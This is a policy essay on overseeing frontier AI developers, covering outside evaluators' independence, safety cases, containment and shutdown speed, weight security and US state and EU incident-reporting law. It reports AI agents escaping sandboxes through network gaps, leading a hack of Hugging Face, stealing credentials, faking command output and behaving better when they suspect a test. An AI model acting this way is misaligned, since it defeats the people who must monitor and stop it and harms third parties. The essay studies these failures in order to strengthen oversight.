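OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove similar material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers if redactions have affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

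### Who could still stop an unwelcome finding?

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that an agent escaped last month and that a manager let it carry on. The evaluator asks for the alert records, but OpenAI refuses because they fall outside the agreed scope, and it also declines to confirm the engineer's story. Apollo could then report that it had asked OpenAI to confirm something and that OpenAI had not done so, but it probably could not report what the engineer had said.

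If Transluce found the same thing in the transcripts of an internal-only model, it would have proof but could not publish it. This ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the pilot. An internal research model led the attack on Hugging Face, so under these terms the public would have learned nothing about the attack from Transluce unless OpenAI had chosen to release the information.

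Transluce will still give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards. This makes it hard for OpenAI's executives to keep bad news from the committee once an assessor has found it, which is an improvement on May and June 2026. But the executives have considerable influence over what the assessors find and what the public hears.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting commitments it made under a White House agreement, which may be true even if the pilot does not meet Altman's earlier promise.

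Developers have legitimate reasons to want some limits on outside evaluation. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to safety, and their notes can end up in court. A US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that invites scrutiny also runs legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that this could discourage voluntary assessments, but think developers will have to bear much of the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company wouldn't reassure anyone.

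They recommend stronger terms. A developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing access, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer would publish its response. Serious problems would go to the board and, if the board failed to deal with them, eventually to a government body. A developer could still refuse to show evaluators something, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

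A weak assessment can also do harm if people mistake it for general approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Its example is a New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

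### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that an auditor's terms of employment affect the findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires heavily polluting plants to commission environmental audits, and the plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system over two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

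The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, the assigned auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

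Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the results were not simply due to better auditors.

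In response, the plants cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports had this effect because they went to a regulator that could punish serious offenders.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central payment may achieve little without the repeat measurements. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that competent people will report what their client wants if the client can replace them, and that better rules can largely prevent this.

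By this standard, AI evaluation has solved part of the problem. METR took no payment from OpenAI in August, and Transluce is taking none for the pilot. But OpenAI chose the four assessors, can veto some of their staff, and need not invite any of them again. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the evaluators and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Repeating it would be harder than in Gujarat, where technicians had standard instruments for measuring smoke. Two competent teams might study the same AI model and reasonably disagree about whether it was deceptive.

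### Ties to AI companies and to effective altruism

Some critics doubt the evaluators' independence because of personal ties. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

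METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This is a good answer about the August report, but it does not cover METR's new assessments at OpenAI, where a committee of the Foundation's board now hears assessors' concerns. If the same investigator took part in those assessments, METR would need to disclose the connection and explain how it was managing it.

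Critics also point to evaluators' ties with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good possible. Many of its members see AI as a grave danger. Such ties might make an evaluator too ready to find a threat, while ties to a company might make the same person too lenient, and these biases may not cancel out. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judge them. The nuclear industry applies the same reasoning when it includes staff from other power companies on its inspection teams.

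None of these connections shows that any particular finding is wrong. They matter more than they would in most sciences, though, because outsiders cannot check the work. Nobody outside OpenAI can reread the 1,300 transcripts to see whether METR was fair, so readers have to trust the people who read them. The most useful safeguard would be to give the same evidence to a second team with different friends and different opinions about AI. If the two teams agreed, that would also protect the evaluators from unfair suspicion.

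Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as independent supervision.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures are good but depend on their goodwill, which is not enough. This objection applies no matter how honest the evaluators are.

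### Too few people to read it all

Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take staff off pre-release model testing to do it. An evaluator may need to know as much as a senior researcher at the company to judge whether today's safety methods will work on next year's models. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to attract more people. In the meantime, it would help to share contracts and methods and to have several organisations work together on one assessment.

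In August, three investigators had to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been responsible for roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. METR found that these AI reviewers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

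METR saw no sign that its AI assistants had lied, but was not confident that it would have caught them if they had. It also thinks, probably rightly, that people alone could not have done the work in the time available. Checking part of the analysis with another company's model would reduce the risk of missing a lie, as long as the two models did not share faults. Having more human investigators and more than six days would reduce it further.

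### Models that recognise a test

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can be fooled if a model behaves better during tests. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, in which signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also describe an experimental Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected that the model was severely misaligned.

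Embedded evaluators have a partial answer, because they can look at what models did when nobody was testing their character. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model has never tried it during internal use.
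4. If the model reasoned about doing it, somebody would notice.

Only the second depends mainly on how the model behaves in tests. For the others, evaluators can examine training data, monitoring systems and records of ordinary work. They can also compare versions of the model saved during training. If signs of scheming rise and then suddenly vanish, the training may have removed the scheming or merely taught the model to hide it. An outsider who sees only the final version would not know that the signs had ever appeared.

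The model can also falsify records. METR found that agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts it studied. All the fakes it saw were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable agent's might be harder to detect.

Some of the most useful facts about control, such as which activities the monitors cover, do not depend on the model's honesty at all.

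## What security and evidence should be in place before a project goes ahead?

Before a dangerous training run or test begins, a developer should have safeguards that somebody has seriously tried to break, a written argument that those safeguards are good enough, and an executive who is accountable for both. It should also have decided who can stop the work and what would justify restarting it. By November 2026, OpenAI had published rules on most of these points. They are much stricter than the rules it had that spring, but they leave the standard for a restart vague.

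Managers cannot leave all this to security specialists, because many of the choices are about money and deadlines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, and reports that the wider security work has brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Specialists can design such safeguards, but an executive usually has to approve the spending. That executive does not need to know how to build a sandbox, but should know what it has to prevent, who tried to break out of it, whether those people also built it, and what has changed since they tried.

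### The danger before release

A model can do harm long before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains why the company now has strict controls on research, and a detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the reasons. Models in research have not finished their safety training or passed the reviews required before release. Researchers may also run them on a far larger scale than any product. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

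Developers have nevertheless often protected this stage least, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI left its usual filters out of the July hacking tests, which is a sensible way to measure ability but makes safety depend entirely on the remaining safeguards. At other times developers misjudge where the danger is. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include the hacking tests.

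Written policies can have the same gap. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but only "in some cases" to models in internal use. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving it to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
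|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and experiments in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside isolation | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

The move to internal deployment deserves more attention than it usually gets. The model gains access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI recognises this as a large change in risk. The company must also rely more on the model behaving well, which is hard to establish by testing. As one check, OpenAI replays records of its coding assistant's past work to see how the new model behaves. This gives better evidence than an artificial exercise, but only about the kinds of work that employees already do.

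### What goes into a safety case

Developers in older industries often have to write a safety case before doing something dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's conclusion to the setting in which people will use the system. A good case for running a model offline provides little support for running it with internet access. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to bring the method to AI, urged governments to encourage companies to write and share such cases.

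A safety case starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. It then presents evidence, such as test results, design records and experience with similar systems, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. The case should also state its assumptions, meaning anything the argument depends on that nobody has shown to be true. An independent challenger then looks for ways the claim could be false. The challenger is most useful for finding unstated assumptions, because people can make assumptions without noticing.

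Suppose a team claims that its training run cannot reach the internet. The team argues that a firewall blocks every outgoing connection from the training machines. As evidence, it supplies the firewall's settings and the results of a test in which engineers tried to reach 200 outside addresses from one of the machines and failed every time.

The challenger, who works on another team, asks how the claim could be false even if all this evidence is correct. The 200 attempts took the same route, so they are closer to one test than to 200. They show that a training machine cannot connect to the internet directly, but the claim also depends on an assumption the team never stated, that no other machine will pass messages on. The challenger asks for a list of every internal service the run uses and finds that one fetches software updates from outside, so the claim is unsupported even though the firewall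 works.

The team could now cut that service off from the internet or do without it. If it can do neither, it has to drop the claim and argue instead that somebody would catch and stop an escape before it did harm. If the team cuts the service off, it revises its case to claim that the list is complete and that nothing on it can connect to the outside. The team also names an engineer to keep the list up to date, and the case lapses if anyone adds a service without a new review.

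Even then, the executive should not sign a statement that the run "cannot" reach the internet. The challenger may have missed other routes, especially if the model is better at finding them. The executive could honestly state that two people who did not build the system spent a week looking for a way out and found none. This is less reassuring, but it gives the executive a good reason to also insist on an alarm and a working way to stop the run.

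Something similar happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in an offline training environment used a gap in the network's filtering to send a question to an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had written that it had designed its new controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to give access to the internet. This statement may have been accurate, since a missing filter is not quite the same as a compromised service. But it did not cover every way out, and a challenger might have asked which ones it left open. OpenAI has since blocked the agent's route in two independent layers.

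### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

Eight days after that escape, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. A signed safety case from OpenAI is therefore not yet equivalent to an aircraft's certificate, and even aircraft certification has sometimes failed.

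The most promising part of the guidelines makes specific people responsible for challenging, approving and overseeing a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk separately and write a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

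Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leaders could overrule its safety advisers. The new veto makes it easier to stop a run than to start one. But requiring three leaders to agree is little safer than requiring one if they all trust the same document. The dissent report is valuable because it gives them a second document to read. Like any added veto, the new veto will also block some safe runs.

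Everyone who holds this veto works for OpenAI, so the veto is not institutional oversight. The guidelines do let the board's Safety and Security Committee see the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. They also call for a plan to pause every affected run at once if somebody finds a flaw that undermines a case. But the main requirement, as worded, applies to training runs, and the July attack happened during an evaluation. Evaluations of dangerous abilities need a safety case at least as much as training runs do, because they are meant to bring those abilities out.

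### Protecting the model weights

All these measures depend on the developer having the only copy of the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitors or off switch, and the developer cannot take the copy back. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company's defences should usually defeat.

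| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies pursuing a top priority |

An AI agent that works inside a company's network has some of the same advantages as a dishonest employee, although RAND had human thieves in mind. In July, agents collected hundreds of passwords and keys from OpenAI's research computers. A company should therefore ensure that one stolen login is never enough to copy the weights, even if it thinks foreign spies aren't interested in it.

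Most large developers promise some protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the published policies of twelve companies, lists the security of model weights among their common components. But the promises are hard to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind relate their security plans to RAND's levels, according to *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. OpenAI's May framework lists encryption, logging, physical security and a rule that several people must approve access, but it does not specify a RAND level, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI expects its defences to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence agency.

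Naming a security level gives a company a useful target, but the company still has to show that it has reached it. For the lower levels, it could hire a team with the skills and budget of the relevant attacker to try to steal the weights. This is much harder at SL4 and SL5, because few private firms can imitate a major state's best hackers. A company that claims to be safe from them is probably relying on its own judgement or on help from a government.

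### How quickly can OpenAI stop a model?

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output in any research job within 35 seconds, even if the researcher who wrote the experiment did not include a way to stop it. If the system breaks down, models in frontier research stop too, so a fault interrupts OpenAI's work instead of leaving the company unable to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that 35 seconds is the maximum and that the company is trying to reduce it. Public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

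The 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the model. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Under those rules, a dangerous job could run for about an hour before the 35 seconds began.

In the September escape, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until a person stopped it by hand. A model reaching the internet should surely count as one of the most serious alerts. If this one did, staff took five times as long as the August rule allowed. That was still an improvement on the five and a half hours of 19 July, but by September OpenAI had the right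 rule, which it had lacked in July, and did not manage to follow it.

OpenAI now says that it automatically stops a research job if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It intended to do the same in September. The best evidence that the new system works would be unannounced drills, timed from a planted violation to the model's last output. Developers could publish the slowest time as well as the average.

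Other developers have published less that an outsider could check. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared eight companies' plans for keeping control of their internal models. It found no public plan at Anthropic or OpenAI and an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had a named commander for emergencies, had held a full drill within the past year, and could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. That time isn't directly comparable with the 35 seconds because the tasks are different. Holding a drill also teaches a company things about handling an emergency that it wouldn't learn from writing a plan.

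Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tied the duty to make their case to a future level of ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, promised a written argument about misaligned models once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers. Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case that would hold even if the model were trying to undermine human control. That standard is demanding, and it is right for a model whose character nobody can verify. OpenAI's newer guidelines apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run, so the company doesn't first have to recognise that a model has become dangerous.

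### Who decides that it is safe to restart?

Pressure to restart begins as soon as work stops, because expensive computers sit idle while rivals keep working. In July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after it discovered the takeover of an internal service. After the September escape, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. Before restarting, it planned to confirm that its repairs worked and to run more tests in which people or models tried to break through them. It also decided to start a fresh training run rather than continue training the model that had escaped.

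OpenAI also restarted its research jobs gradually after the attack on Hugging Face, reviewing them one at a time and giving priority to those that served safety and alignment. In August, many jobs involving its new Astra model were still on hold because they did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

Outsiders still cannot tell from this how good the evidence has to be. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticises the company's decision earlier in the summer to restore access to its long-horizon model. OpenAI had replayed some of the model's past misconduct and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of it, and that what they missed was minor, but it did not say what result would have been too poor. The post makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's rule for models with "Critical" abilities, which requires development to halt until the company has specified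 safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI has not published that standard, so it could set it at whatever level its safeguards achieve. The gap began to matter in practice on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

Before a pause ends, OpenAI could write down which results would keep the work stopped. It could do this even if, as it might fairly argue, nobody knows enough to fix exact numbers and a bad number could be worse than expert judgement. The post mentions a proposal by the researchers Alaga and Schuett to set the bar for restarting higher than the bar for stopping. This makes sense, because a developer that has just had a surprise has learned that its earlier confidence was misplaced. The person who approves the restart should not have a deadline that depends on it.

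### The Nimrod's safety case

Some safety cases have been very bad. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the plane. In an official review published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. An independent adviser took part but did not prevent these failings.

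Critics can therefore argue that safety cases make matters worse, because a thick document reassures people who would otherwise have stayed worried. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by asking how the aircraft might kill someone instead of collecting reasons why it would not.

OpenAI's own documents contain a security assurance that did not match events. Its May framework states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models cannot freely connect to the outside. That same month, agents in its research network got onto the internet. The framework also requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, which must include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is an excellent rule, but somebody has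 to notice when one of those conditions occurs and be willing to act.

Several people who worked on safety at OpenAI doubt that documents are the main problem. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the July attack. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. If this account is right, OpenAI had less excuse for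 trusting its sandbox than its own timeline suggests, and a better form would not have changed the executives' decision.

The dissent report is OpenAI's best protection against such attitudes, but its author has to feel safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. Even so, whoever has to write the next dissent report will probably think about what happened to them.

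A company can check whether safety cases are working by counting how often they lead to changes. If a hundred dissent reports never delay a run, shrink an experiment or add a safeguard, either the projects were very well planned or people are ignoring the reports. The company could give its board that count every few months, with examples, and let outside evaluators choose some of the cases to examine in full.

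## What does the law require of AI developers, and who enforces it?

State laws in the US require the largest AI developers to publish safety rules and follow them, but let the developers write those rules. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to report serious incidents, but define such incidents so narrowly that an agent could escape from a test and break into another company without anyone having to tell the state.

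### Four sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same thresholds and mostly the same definitions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

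| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start a year later | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Given to the EU's AI Office under the code |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days under the code |
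| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No, but the code generally calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. A code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the European Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

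### Rules that developers write for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including testing for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights, using outside assessors and managing the risks of internal use. But the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer can lawfully write a framework that promises little and is easy to follow. If the state can penalise only broken promises, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer of them.

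KQED reports a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days, but it does not stop the developer from weakening its commitments.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, defends this approach in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies free to experiment and let the state base its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is sensible when nobody is sure which safeguards work. A detailed standard written in 2025 would probably have missed some of the ways agents got out of their sandboxes in 2026. But the same argument supports changing the law now that those escapes have demonstrated a risk.

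Compliance with SB 53 should not cost much. California's legislature noted in the bill that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and the revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties. The law's main effect was to make voluntary promises binding, and the fact that developers were already publishing frameworks suggests that the law may have changed their behaviour only a little.

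SB 53's penalties are small for the largest American developers. A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Bad publicity probably worries the largest American developers more than SB 53's penalties do.

SB 53 also lacks a good way to check whether a company is keeping its promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

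Large developers must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives the state some information about models before their release. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so if it sincerely overestimates its control over a model, the summary will repeat that mistake.

### The audit in Illinois

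California's SB 53, as enacted, does not require independent audits of AI developers. An earlier version would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year to check whether the developers were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That version would have delayed the requirement to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

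Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. An auditor who looked only at written policies could still miss gaps in the developer's monitoring.

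The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire it the next year. Auditors in Gujarat underreported pollution under a similar arrangement. Illinois law does not provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work.

An audit may also show only that a company has faithfully followed a weak framework. The public will get a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it. Illinois officials can ask for the report, but the developer may also redact their copy, for example to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity. Officials who cannot insist on the full version will find it hard to judge whether the redactions are fair.

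### An agent escapes during an internal test

Suppose a large developer in California is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on 1 February 2027. An agent leaves its sandbox, breaks into a company that stores hospital records and copies private files. At 9 a.m. that day, the developer's staff work out what happened. Nobody is hurt, but the company that was broken into spends $20 million dealing with the break-in.

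All three states require a report of a "critical safety incident", which they define in four ways. Two of the definitions involve death or bodily injury caused by someone obtaining or altering the model weights without permission, or by a loss of control over the model. Neither applies, because nobody was hurt.

Another definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. On the natural reading, this requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so $20 million of damage falls far short.

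The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It might apply if the agent had faked its records to hide the escape. The states exclude deception in tests designed to bring it out, but that exclusion may not cover a test designed to bring out hacking. The developer's lawyers would probably argue that a few faked records do not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

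Lawyers have the same doubts about the real attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote in a commentary that it is "far from clear" whether the three laws would have required a report. Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services was more definite, telling a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

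Now suppose the break-in also shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because treatment comes too late. The developer has lost control of a model and someone has suffered bodily injury, so it should report the incident. Its lawyers might still dispute whether the agent caused the injury or the hospital should have had a better backup. If staff learn about both the escape and the injury at 9 a.m. on 1 February, these are the deadlines:

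| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 16 February |
| New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 February |
| Illinois | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 9 a.m. on 4 February |
| EU code | AI Office | 6 February for a serious cybersecurity breach, 16 February for serious harm to the patient's health |

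If other patients were still in immediate danger, all three states would require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York and the EU might not be entitled to a report. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a model that had run only in California. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the model were already on sale in Europe, the code would probably require a report even in the first version of the story, because serious cybersecurity breaches are one of the code's categories. The European rules therefore cover more kinds of harm than the American ones but may not cover the unreleased models involved in some of the worst incidents so far.

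The state agencies must review the report and may share it with other parts of government. The public cannot obtain it through a records request and will see only anonymised totals in an annual summary. None of the three states penalises the escape itself, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer failed to report the escape, made misleading statements or broke its own framework. The hospital and the patient would have to seek compensation under ordinary law.

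When each deadline starts matters almost as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. That wording is better suited to an overconfident company, which could not easily postpone the deadline by failing to draw the obvious conclusion. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, knew on 27 June that agents were outside their limits but saw no need to stop them. If somebody had been injured, that knowledge could have been enough to start the 72 hours. But no deadline starts if nobody at the company notices anything, as happened for months after the January attack by one of Anthropic's models.

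### Can a developer be punished for overstating its control?

All three states forbid frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans are the closest the state laws come to prohibiting developers from overstating their control over AI systems.

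A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest mistake after careful testing would usually be exempt. An executive who sincerely believed a sandbox was containing its agents, but ignored clear signs that they had left it, would meet the first condition but probably not the second. The bans can therefore apply to statements based on wishful thinking as well as to lies, though proving that a belief was unreasonable will require internal records.

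The bans do not cover every overstatement. A company that wrongly tells customers its hacking tests are offline could argue that the claim had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The bans also do not apply to a company that overestimates its control but makes no public claim about it.

The duty to comply with a published framework may be more powerful, because it has no exemption for good faith. For example, if OpenAI's May 2026 framework counts as its framework under SB 53, California could argue that the company broke its assurance about sandboxing, whatever its staff believed. OpenAI could reply that a sandbox with an unknown flaw is still a sandbox. If courts interpret such assurances strictly, companies will have more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

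Unlike SB 53, consumer law has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's Unfair Competition Law, one basis for the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, covers misleading business statements on any subject. It also covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices nationwide. These laws are better suited than SB 53 to false assurances about ordinary security, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong. They do not require a company to write down its safeguards or report an AI system's escape.

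Public nuisance, the other basis for California's lawsuit, does not require a misleading statement. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. A court that accepted this argument could hold a developer responsible for a dangerous test even if the developer had never promised that the test was safe.

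In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This power would be useful in an investigation, but it does not cover reassuring claims made to the public, such as those in a blog post.

### Enforcement so far

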